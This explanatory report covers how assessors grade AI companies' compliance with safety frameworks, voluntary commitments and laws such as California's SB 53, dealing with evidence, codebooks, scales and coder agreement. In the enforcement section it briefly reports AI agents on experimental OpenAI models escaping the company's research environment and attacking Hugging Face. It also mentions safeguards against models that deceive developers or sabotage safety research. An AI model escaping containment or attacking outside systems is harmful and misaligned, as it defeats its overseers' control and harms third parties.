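# Grading whether AI safety policies are met: how to make the judgments reliable

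## What a compliance grade claims, and what makes it reliable

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents on how they intend to keep those models from causing severe harm. Researchers, campaign groups and regulators read these documents and grade whether each company has met, partly met or not met its promises or legal requirements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists people who can use such grades: regulators checking legal duties, investors judging their exposure, firms that build products on the models, and civil society groups pressing for stricter rules. But every grade depends on how someone interprets a text, and a second reader may grade the same text differently.

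Assessors grade a company against commitments, which are its stated promises or legal duties. They turn each commitment into one or more indicators, which are specific questions that each receive one grade. A coder is a person who assigns the grades, and the codebook contains the written rules on what evidence counts and what earns each grade. The unit of work is the company–indicator pair, or one company on one question. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies on 65 criteria, which made 780 pairs.

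### The documents and the yardsticks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its AI models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are two early examples. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual parts. The company sets out which catastrophes concern it and how a model could cause them; how it will test for the dangerous abilities involved; which safeguards it will apply at each level of ability; and how it will make sure its staff follow the policy. Much of a framework therefore consists of conditional promises to take a particular measure if tests show a particular ability.

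A model card accompanies one model and reports the tests the company ran and the safeguards it applied. OpenAI calls its versions system cards. California law requires a similar document, called a transparency report, before a developer deploys a frontier model. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a published system or model card can serve as one. Coders find most of the promises in the framework and most of the evidence in the cards and reports, all of which the company writes.

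The oldest of the main standards are voluntary. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House, among other things, that they would do internal and external security testing before release and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Alaga and colleagues count 13 signatories that had not yet published a framework and promised to do so before the Paris summit of February 2025.

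Frameworks now have a legal basis in the European Union and California. The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings reports that critics worry companies will deliberately stay just below these thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework and keep it current. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the framework must also address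 catastrophic risk from models the company uses only internally. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold for catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The most important part of SB 53 for grading requires a large developer to follow its own framework and bars it from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. This turns the company's own policy into a legal duty. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

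### Three claims behind one grade

A coder who writes "met" may mean that the document contains the promise, that published evidence shows the company kept the promise, or that the company complied with the law. An invented company, Norvane, promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and that Norvane will publish a summary of the results. Nine days after releasing a model, Norvane publishes a model card that names the laboratory and gives the dates of the tests but contains no results. An invented state law requires companies to publish their report on outside testing no later than the day of release.

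| Claim | What the coder compares | Grade for Norvane |
|---|---|---|
| The document contains the promise | The indicator with the framework | Met: the framework promises both the tests and the summary |
| Published evidence shows that the company kept the promise | The framework with the model card | Partly met: a laboratory ran the tests, but Norvane published no results |
| The company has satisfied the law | The statute with the model card and its date | Not met: the report came nine days late |

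All three grades are correct, but an assessor who prints only one of them can mislead readers. A reader who finds "Norvane, outside testing: met" in a league table will probably take it as a statement about what Norvane does, although the coder read only the framework.

A company can do well on one claim because it does badly on another. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to weighty actions like pausing development. A promise to consider a pause earns a poor grade for its text, but it is nearly impossible to break, so the company will seldom fail on conduct, while a rival that made an exact promise can be found to have broken it. None of the three claims covers whether keeping a promise would keep risk low. Alaga and colleagues call this effectiveness and grade it separately from adherence.

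The three claims get different answers for OpenAI's recent releases. In May 2026 the company published its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy that SB 53 requires. Forlini (2026), reporting with Beatrice Nolan in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, writes that OpenAI commits in the framework to assess each new model on four risks (cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control) and to assign it a tier from one to three on each. So the document contains the promise. The system cards for the next three major releases, GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, contain no tiers. On the published evidence, a coder would have to write "not met", while noting that outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them without publishing them. The Midas Project,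 a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI violated the law at least three times in 2026, and OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently the same evidence gets the same grade. Validity is whether the grade measures what its publisher thinks it measures. Two coders might check whether each company's framework mentions outside testing and agree on every company. If their organisation publishes the result as a ranking of which companies submit to outside testing, the grades are reliable but the ranking is invalid, because neither coder checked whether any testing took place.

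The rate at which two coders agree puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, but no lower limit. Suppose every company–indicator pair has one correct grade, and the coders give the same grade on a share *a* of the pairs, which is their raw agreement. At most one coder can be right on each pair where they differ, so even if both are right wherever they agree, their average accuracy is at most *a* + (1 − *a*)/2 = (1 + *a*)/2. With raw agreement of 70%, that limit is 85%. Their accuracy could be far lower, because both coders may make the same mistakes.

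Assessors can test reliability in three ways. The easiest is to have one coder grade the same evidence twice, some weeks apart, without seeing the earlier grades. If the grades differ, the coder's standards have drifted or the coder was careless. A stricter test has two coders independently grade the same evidence using the same codebook. How closely their grades agree is called intercoder reliability, and low agreement is often a sign of unclear wording in the codebook or the company's documents. The most demanding test is for a new team to repeat the whole study, from the search for documents to the final scores.

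Passing an easier reliability test is weak evidence of passing a harder one. A coder who reads a rule in an unusual way can repeat that reading exactly a month later. Two colleagues who attended the same meetings may share unwritten conventions that a team elsewhere, working only from the codebook, would not know. Coders who receive the same folder of documents cannot disagree about which documents belong in it, so only a full repetition, including the search for documents, can expose that kind of difference.

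### Where differences between coders come from

Coders may disagree because they found different evidence. OpenAI uses two frameworks at once, the older Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. With GPT-6 Astra, it published an evaluation under the Preparedness Framework that rated the model "critical" for cyber risk. A careful coder who compares the release with that framework will find a risk rating, while an equally careful coder who uses the Frontier Governance Framework will find the rating missing. Evidence can also differ because SB 53 lets developers redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. An outside coder and a regulator could therefore grade different versions of the same document.

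The company's text may be ambiguous. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cyber risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against models that deceive their developers or sabotage safety research, and said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed the model lacked, but conceded that its own wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found the same documents clear. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly put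 these safeguards in place, this time for the large-scale use of models inside the company.

Better drafting of that passage would not have settled the whole dispute. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Two coders could agree on what the promise means and still disagree about whether a proxy test is enough to show that the condition that triggers it never arose.

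That is a gap in the grading rules, and published rubrics have such gaps too. Alaga and colleagues propose a six-step scale on which a framework with "minor areas for improvement" earns a B, one with "notable" areas a C, and one with "major" areas a D. These words don't specify where minor ends and notable begins. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that the six steps may be hard to tell apart, and that criteria that are hard to measure objectively might produce inconsistent scores.

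Coders also differ in severity. One treats a company's silence as failure, while another gives the benefit of the doubt where the document is ambiguous. The difference is recognisable because the severe coder's grades are lower across all companies. If each coder grades every company, the ranking may stay the same, but the number of commitments graded "met" will depend on the coder. If the coders divide the companies between them, the ranking is also distorted, because some companies are graded by the more severe coder.

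The most ordinary cause of error is a slip, such as skipping a footnote, opening last year's version of a policy or typing a grade into the wrong row. Slips occur more or less at random, and even a careful team makes some in a large study. An error rate of 1% across 780 pairs would leave about eight wrong grades.

The cause of a disagreement matters because not all disagreements are the assessors' fault. Slips and loose rules are faults in the assessment. But when trained coders keep disagreeing about one sentence in a framework, the fault may lie with the company that wrote it. The disagreement is then a finding about how far outsiders can hold the company to that sentence.

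### What rides on the grades now

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a breach of a developer's own framework can be one. Stelling and colleagues observed in 2025 that what constitutes a violation was legally unclear, and it remains so in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, still lists how much detail frameworks need among the choices open to California. It describes the law as relying on companies to design their own practices and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more critical, and finds that the law provides "disclosure of intent" where verified compliance is needed. The two differ less than this suggests, because the Carnegie report also concludes that California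 must strengthen its capacity to evaluate and assess.

Enforcement so far has not addressed the question. When the Midas Project made its allegation in February, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the attack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The state opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

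California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, as ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which is the kind of claim that coders grade. It also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, even an investigator with legal powers has struggled to get beyond the published record that outside coders depend on.

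No court appears to have decided yet what counts as a company breaking its own framework. A coder who grades a company "not met" on the duty to follow its framework is therefore predicting how a judge would read the statute and the company's promise.

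## Fixing the evidence before anyone grades

Coders, like judges, need a record that everyone involved can inspect, because two people who have read different pages can give different grades without disagreeing about anything. An assessment of the AI Elections Accord shows how the choice of text can change a grade. In February 2024, 27 technology companies made eight promises in the accord about deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center (2025), a policy institute at New York University, graded each company separately on each text in which the company had reported its progress. The same assessors gave Anthropic's letter to Senator Mark Warner and its update on the accord's website different grades on four of the eight promises. On transparency, the letter earned "partially met" and the update earned "met", but the letter earned the higher grade on detecting deceptive content.

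Coders can agree much less often when they search for evidence separately. Suppose one passage determines the correct grade for an indicator, each coder searches alone and finds it with probability *p*, and both always grade correctly what they have read. They agree when both find the passage or both miss it, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.8, they agree 68% of the time. An assessor who saw only that figure might rewrite the codebook, although every disagreement came from the search. The 68% also includes the 4% of cases in which both coders miss the passage and agree on a wrong grade.

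Finding evidence and judging it should therefore be separate jobs. Searchers assemble a folder of evidence for each company–indicator pair, and coders start reading only after the folder is closed to additions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) used roughly this method to score 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies wrote their own reports, the Index team compiled reports for the other six, and two team members then scored every indicator from the same report. A second searcher should repeat the search for a sample of pairs, because coders who share a folder cannot detect a faulty search.

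### Which documents count

Under the narrowest rule, graders use only one document per company. Stelling and colleagues, of the nonprofit SaferAI, graded only companies' frameworks, although SaferAI's 2024 edition had drawn on all public documents, including system cards and research papers. They give three reasons for the change. First, a framework is a formal commitment to continuing a practice, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for dangers nobody has listed. If Anthropic's framework doesn't mention the practice, outsiders cannot tell whether it continues. Second, companies differ in how much they publish, so using all public documents could favour large companies. Third, model cards vary in depth, even within one company.

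The rule keeps the reading manageable, at a little over 100 pages for 12 companies, but it leaves out what the companies actually do. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. A grade based on the framework alone cannot reflect that. The choice of documents also affects rankings. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which counts more kinds of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

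Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, accepted as evidence anything a company had deliberately published about itself. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis so that each company would control its own score. They first collected the main documents for each of 16 companies. Then, for each company and indicator, they used a standard query to ask Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They checked every link it returned and used the tool only to supplement their own search.

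This wider rule admits evidence of conduct, but only as the company describes it. The query searched for things the company had done, and the ban on outside sources excluded most evidence that might contradict the company's account. The scoring also favoured companies. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point therefore means that some favourable evidence exists, not that the company's whole record is favourable.

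### The cut-off date, the version and the model

Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024 for every company, so some had less time to act than others. The first signatories had about 17 months to carry out their promises, while Apple, which signed in July 2024, had five. Apple had the lowest score, 13%, which may be partly because it had less time.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records each country's laws and public bodies as they stood on 31 August 2026, and its actions, such as enforcement, from 1 January 2024 to that day. Company assessments also need a single date for the wording of a policy and a period for conduct, which occurs over time.

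Assessors can also keep updating the grades until the assessment closes, instead of fixing a cutoff date for evidence. When a company revised its framework during the assessment, Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This keeps the grades current, but assessors have to reopen finished work after each revision.

The choice of policy version can decide a grade. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version of August 2025 has none, so only a coder who reads the draft would find that the model exceeded a limit. For Anthropic, Stelling and colleagues used version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3 came out after their assessment closed, and reviewers for another index have since criticised it for retreating from earlier promises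 to pause. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues set aside because the older policy was more comprehensive. That is a sensible reason in a study of how good the promises are, but an assessor grading legal compliance would need whichever document the law makes binding.

A workable rule is to grade a policy's text in the version in force at the cut-off, and to grade conduct against the version in force when the company acted.

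Assessors must also decide in advance which model to grade. Wang and colleagues graded each company's flagship model at the cut-off, and Wan and colleagues used the flagship as of May 2025. This works for commitments about a company's most capable system, but not for a promise to test every new model, since a company could test its flagship thoroughly and skip a smaller release. To grade that promise, the searcher needs a list of all models released in the period.

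Even a model's name may not identify what the company tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times. Only two of the nine publish a central list of the dated version each general name currently refers to, and none lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety documents. The folder should therefore record the exact version named in the model card, and coders should not assume that the card describes what customers use today.

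### Press reports and answers from companies

For the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it by indicator on grading sheets. The institute preferred company sources but also included press reports, benchmark results and answers to a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven experts worked from the same sheets, each grading the areas they knew.

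Press reports can reveal what a company would never publish. The reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred criticism of Meta. An assessment limited to Meta's own statements would probably have missed this. But journalists watch some companies more closely than others, so a clean record may only mean that nobody investigated. The reviewers also depend on the staff who prepare the sheets, so if the staff overlook a document, all the reviewers may miss it.

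*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* uses news and research reports to find leads but bases its judgments on primary sources. This works when an article points to a public document, but it excludes well-sourced reporting on conduct that a company conceals.

Survey answers fill gaps in the evidence, but only for companies that reply. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify the answers it receives. It also counts taking part in the survey as an indicator, so a company that declines does worse on that indicator and loses a chance to supply evidence. *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 12 of the 27 companies in the elections accord answered the Brennan Center's request for information.

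The Brennan Center published the correspondence, which includes Amazon's reply from Ellen Schrantz (2025). The requests are a useful model in most respects because they list the texts the Center already had, ask for links and invite an answer to each numbered promise. But they set the deadline as "Monday, January 16th", although January 16th was a Thursday, and the chip designer Arm wrote back to ask which day the Center meant. Amazon replied late, on 28 January, and the Center counted its answer. A company's final grade on each promise was the highest that any of its texts had earned, so the late email raised two of Amazon's eight grades from "partially met" to "met". An assessor who accepts late answers should offer every company the same extension.

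### Saving the passages

Wang and colleagues found that companies withdraw documents or bury them deep in their websites, so a link alone is poor evidence. Abraham and Bucknall recorded a web address, an access date and an exact quotation for each score, producing more than 270 entries. Where a page had changed or was insufficient, they used the Internet Archive's saved copies to reconstruct how it had looked one, three, six and twelve months earlier.

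The quotation should include the surrounding paragraph. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project was over the words "in conjunction with", and a coder who saw the promise without them would read it as unconditional. Each entry should also give the document's title, version and publication date, and include a saved copy in case the page disappears.

Searchers need written instructions too. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (2025), a privacy scorecard for AI coding assistants, fixed four categories of documents in advance and specified, for each criterion, which documents to consult first and which keywords to look for. Instructions like these let a second searcher repeat the search, and an empty result then shows that the chosen terms did not lead to evidence in the places searched.

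### When the search finds nothing

Searches for evidence often find nothing. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which covers 30 widely used AI agents, found no public information for 135 of its 240 safety-related fields. For each gap, the company may have done nothing, it may have acted without publishing anything about it, or the searcher may have missed the page.

A two-value score hides these differences. Wang and colleagues gave a 0 both when the documents they found fell short and when they found none. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have security reasons to keep such measures quiet, so these zeros could reflect either weak security or secrecy.

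In *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center's lowest grade was "Commitment not met or no information provided". According to the method appendix, 65.5% of these grades went to companies that submitted no report, and the other 34.5% to companies whose reports did not address the promise. None of these grades rested on evidence that a company had failed to act, yet the tables show them as "Commitment not met".

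Wang and colleagues defend grading on disclosure alone: the promises were public and prominent, and the companies say they support transparency. The rule also rewards companies for publishing. Against this, only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything. The right treatment depends on what the grade claims. If the indicator asks whether a framework contains a promise, and the coder has read the whole framework, absence is a real finding. If the law requires publication by a certain day, a missing document may itself be the breach. If the indicator asks what the company did, an empty search leaves the question open. Four codes keep these cases apart:

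| What the search produced | What to record |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the company did not do what it promised | Not met |
| A complete document that lacks the item | Not met if the indicator concerns the document's content or a duty to publish; otherwise no evidence found |
| No relevant document | No evidence found, with the places and terms searched; not met if publication was due |
| No product or activity to which the promise could apply | Not applicable, and left out of the total |

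Assessors have scored inapplicable requirements in different ways. Wang and colleagues gave companies that make no audio or image models full credit for labelling AI-generated audio and images. The average score on that commitment was 92% across all the companies assessed, but 84% among the seven that make such models. Abraham and Bucknall instead removed inapplicable questions from the maximum score.

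If assessors code missing evidence separately from failure, they can publish a range. Suppose Norvane, the invented company, meets 16 of 30 indicators, demonstrably fails 4, and leaves no evidence on the other 10. Its score is 53% if it fails all 10 and 87% if it meets them all. Publishing only the 53% would hide that uncertainty from readers.

Without a rule for missing evidence, graders treat it differently. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had almost no evidence on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there either. Abraham and Bucknall handled empty results more carefully. Whenever all companies scored zero on a question, they tried to disprove the result by searching archived pages and appendices for a counterexample, and they recorded the near misses.

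### People and a search agent compared

Wan and colleagues measured how much a search can miss. For the six companies that had not written their own reports (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), they ran a search agent alongside the human team. The agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, could extract text from PDFs and make up to ten web searches per indicator, limited to the company's own sites and pages. Team members then compared the findings and marked where the agent or the human team had found more relevant information. The table gives the mean number of indicators per company.

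| Indicators | Agent missed information that people found | Agent found more than people |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream (34): data, labour and computing used to build the model | 2.83 | 0.50 |
| Model (30): its properties, risks and release | 2.50 | 3.83 |
| Downstream (36): its use, monitoring and usage policies | 2.67 | 8.67 |
| All 100 | 8.00 | 13.00 |

The agent did better for five of the six companies and tied for Alibaba, at 16 indicators each way. It missed about as much in each group, so the difference between the groups comes almost entirely from what it added. Wan and colleagues suggest that upstream information is usually in a few long documents that need close reading, while downstream information is spread across many pages, which gives a tireless searcher the advantage. There may also have been little left to find upstream, since four of the six companies earned between zero and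 three of the 34 upstream points.

Experts still had to check everything the agent returned. The team's errors were mainly omissions, but the agent also returned passages that only looked relevant, and its long answers left more room for them. Spotting these passages often took detailed knowledge of the indicator. The comparison is also limited because the team was judging its own work against the agent's, extra information does not always change a grade, and nobody knows what both missed.

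Even so, the human searchers missed something on about 13% of indicators, which is a strong reason not to rely on a single human search. The results favour having people read the long technical documents closely while an agent searches the scattered pages. An expert should then remove the false finds before the folder is final, because every coder will see any that remain, and some may accept them as evidence.

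## Writing the codebook: from a vague commitment to rules for each grade

Coders who read the same evidence can still disagree if nobody has told them what earns each grade. The commitments rarely specify this. The White House commitments of 2023 take up three pages, and Wang and colleagues found no criteria in them for deciding whether a company had done enough. Whoever writes the codebook has to supply those criteria, which largely determine what the grades mean.

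### From eight commitments to 30 questions

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording of each from the commitments. The commitment on rewarding outsiders who report flaws produced two indicators, and the one on public reporting produced seven. Each indicator is worth one point, so public reporting makes up 23% of a company's score and rewards for reporting flaws make up 7%, only because the public reporting commitment contained more separate items. An assessor can avoid this unequal weighting by averaging the indicators within each commitment before combining the averages.

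The seventh commitment shows how the conversion works. Its title is about research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. In the text, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" (the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children and managing the risks of AI proactively. Wang and colleagues split this into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, whether it advances AI safety research, whether it takes steps to advance privacy, and whether it takes steps to protect children.

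The split into four questions left out proactive risk management and bias. Managing risks in general is probably too broad to grade, but bias could have had its own question. An author can catch such gaps by labeling each phrase of the commitment with the indicator that covers it and explaining why any phrase has no indicator.

Careful people could still disagree about whether a company "empowers" a team, so Wang and colleagues wrote two tests. The company must explicitly identify such a team, and its documents must indicate that it gives the team adequate resources, the authority to address risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. They had made trust and safety assessments part of preparing to launch a model and authorised the teams to use a full range of tools to block malicious actors.

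Authority is fairly easy to check, because a coder can look for something the team is allowed to do. "Adequate" resources are harder to check. If a company writes that it has doubled its trust and safety staff, one coder will accept this and another will want to know how many people it started with. A tighter test would require the company to publish a staff number or budget, or to name a decision the team can make or block, such as delaying a launch. Coders would then not have to judge adequacy, but a company that reported a team of three would pass.

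It also helps to write down what does not count. All 16 companies belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up, and each earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information. Wang and colleagues did not count membership as sharing information with the government, because that indicator required non-public information and they found no sign that companies shared any through the consortium. They also did not count selling AI to the government, testifying in Congress or being under investigation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with the government, because they had agreed to give the AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. Without these exclusions, a coder could reasonably have given that point to all 16 companies.

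Wang and colleagues developed their detailed criteria during scoring, as disagreements arose. This is a good way to find loose wording, but after each change someone has to regrade the earlier pairs under the new rule. Testing the codebook on a small pilot set first is less work.

The Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues gives every indicator a name, a short definition, notes on which practices satisfy it and an example of a disclosure that does. A codebook can also usefully include a near miss, which is a passage that looks as if it qualifies but doesn't, and explain why it fails.

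### Choosing a scale

Wang and colleagues chose yes-or-no scoring because narrow questions with two possible answers leave less room for subjective judgment and let scorers concentrate on a single boundary. They acknowledge that this loses information. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for the range of risks that testers covered because their tests addressed every risk area in the commitment. A company that had covered all but one area would have scored the same as one that had covered none.

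A scale of met, partly met and not met, like the one the Brennan Center used for the elections accord, lets graders record a half-kept promise, and readers understand it without explanation. Its weakness is that graders can put every difficult case in the middle grade.

Stelling and colleagues used seven grades: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. The grades are closer together at the ends because the researchers thought telling absence from a bare mention took more precision than separating frameworks in the middle. The small gaps at the low end are useful where most companies do badly. For example, on promises to look for previously unknown risks, nine of the 12 companies scored 0% and the other three at most 10%.

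But the general descriptions of the steps are loose. A framework scores 25% if it "partially" addresses a topic and 50% if it "moderately" addresses it. Stelling and colleagues concede that this boundary is not always sharp. The description of 50% also calls for "evidence of partial implementation", but they read only frameworks, which mostly contain plans. A coder who took this literally could hardly ever award 50%. The checklists under the individual criteria are therefore a better guide than the general scale.

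Alaga and colleagues propose grading a company's safety framework from A to F on seven broad criteria. Two concern effectiveness: whether the framework would credibly keep risk acceptable, and whether it allows for uncertainty (robustness). Three concern adherence: how feasible the commitments are, how likely the company is to comply, and whether its staff have the power to carry them out. The last two are transparency and external scrutiny. The criteria have 21 indicators between them. The indicators for robustness, for example, are safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revision. They recommend grading the seven criteria because grading all 21 indicators would often take too long.

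This approach lets experts consider factors that a checklist would miss, such as whether an extra safety margin is worth its downsides. But two experts can agree on all four robustness indicators and still give different letter grades because they weigh the indicators differently. Each grade also combines three judgments: how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. A company that has worked hard on an unsolved problem may deserve a B for effort and a D for the remaining gaps, and the rubric has no rule for choosing between them.

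A small error in the rubric shows why codebooks need proofreading. The overview table gives the same question for "clarity" and "comprehensiveness", which is whether the company describes its commitments comprehensively. The main text gives the correct question for clarity, which is whether the company describes its commitments clearly. A grader who used only the table would answer one question twice and never grade clarity.

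In a simple model, coders disagree more often as the number of grades rises. Suppose company–indicator pairs are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and one coder always places a pair higher than the other does by a small amount *d*. The coders give different grades whenever a boundary between two grades lies between their placements. A scale with *k* grades has *k* − 1 boundaries. If these are at least *d* apart, and the lowest is at least *d* above zero, each boundary separates the coders on a share *d* of the pairs, so they disagree on a share (*k* − 1)*d* in total. If *d* is 0.05, they disagree on 5% of pairs when the scale has two grades, 10% when it has three, 25% when it has six and 30% when it has seven.

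Adding grades also makes the disagreements smaller. The steps between the lowest and highest grade always add up to the full score, and the coders fall on opposite sides of each boundary for a share *d* of the pairs, so the average difference between their scores is *d* on every scale. A fine scale does little harm if an assessor publishes only averages over many indicators. An assessor who publishes individual verdicts, such as that a company broke a particular promise, needs coders to agree on each one, which is easier with fewer grades. The position of the boundaries matters too, because real companies are not spread evenly. A boundary that runs through a cluster of similar companies will cause most of the disputes.

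### What "partly met" can mean

Three grades are usually a reasonable compromise for compliance, provided the middle one has a definite meaning. The scores that Stelling and colleagues gave for involving external auditors show how different the reasons for a middle grade can be.

| Company | What its framework contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Annual external audits of compliance with the framework | 90% |
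| Anthropic | Roughly annual outside reviews, limited to whether the company followed its procedures | 75% |
| OpenAI | Outside checks of security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it follows the framework | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Possible use of outside experts, with no commitment to independent audits | 10% |

OpenAI lost marks because its promise covers only some of the elements. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI lost marks mainly because they had not committed themselves. On a three-grade scale, a coder might call all four "partly met", even though only OpenAI has made a commitment.

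Coders may also choose "partly met" because the evidence is thin. If a model card has only one vague sentence about outside testers, a coder who isn't sure what happened may pick the middle grade because it seems safe. Readers could then think the company met part of its commitment, when the coder was only unsure. Coders should record their doubt in a separate confidence column, so the assessor can see which grades to check.

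One remedy is to split the indicator into yes-or-no questions. For external audits, the coder could record whether the company commits to them, whether the audits check that it follows its framework, and whether they check that its safeguards work. This removes the middle grade and lets readers see what is missing. But using three indicators also triples the weight of audits in the total, unless the assessor averages them.

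The other remedy is to list the elements and define the middle grade by how many are present. This suits promises whose parts make sense only together. Under a plain count, a company can meet the easy elements and skip the important one, so the codebook may need to make one element compulsory. Stelling and colleagues do this for proof that a company's security measures are sufficient. A company can earn partial credit for having a process to obtain proof but cannot score above 50% without the proof itself.

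### Rules for the hard cases

Hedged promises are the most common difficulty. Stelling and colleagues score "we may consider" below "we will". For example, xAI's framework committed the company in February 2025 to having outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. The company's score for outside verification of these safeguards has since fallen to 0%.

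A coder cannot just search for the word "may", though, because it can also grant a power. OpenAI writes that its board "may reverse a decision", and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight. A better rule is to ask what the promised action depends on. If it depends on something outsiders can check, such as a model reaching a published test score, the coder should treat the promise as firm and record the condition. If it depends on what the company considers appropriate, the company has not committed itself, and the grade for "does the framework commit to this?" is "not met". The coder should also note that the framework mentions the measure, so that readers can tell a hedged promise from no mention at all.

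When the indicator is about conduct, the coder should record a hedged promise as "no firm promise" and leave the pair out of the compliance total. Suppose a company said it "may" consult outside experts and then did not. Grading this "met" would give the company credit for hedging, while "not met" would wrongly imply that it broke a promise.

Graders can score ambiguity that is not hedging under its own indicator. Alaga and colleagues argue that companies should lose transparency marks if two people could read a commitment and disagree about what it requires. Marking down unclear wording once, under clarity, is fairer than lowering every grade it affects.

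Indicators that don't apply to a company can considerably distort its total. Wang and colleagues gave companies that make no audio or image models automatic credit for watermarking, or labelling AI-generated content, which covered four of the 30 indicators. Such a company with 11 points scores 37%, but without those four indicators it has 7 out of 26, or 27%. Excluding all four may remove too much, because one was about working with other companies on technical standards, which a company that makes only text models can also do. The codebook should therefore state when each indicator applies, rather than when each commitment does.

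Sometimes an indicator applies but the company does not have the information. For example, a developer that rents computing power may not know how much energy its training used. Wan and colleagues now give the point if the developer discloses that it lacks the figure and names the party that has it. This is fair to the developer, but a point on energy use does not necessarily mean that anybody has published the number.

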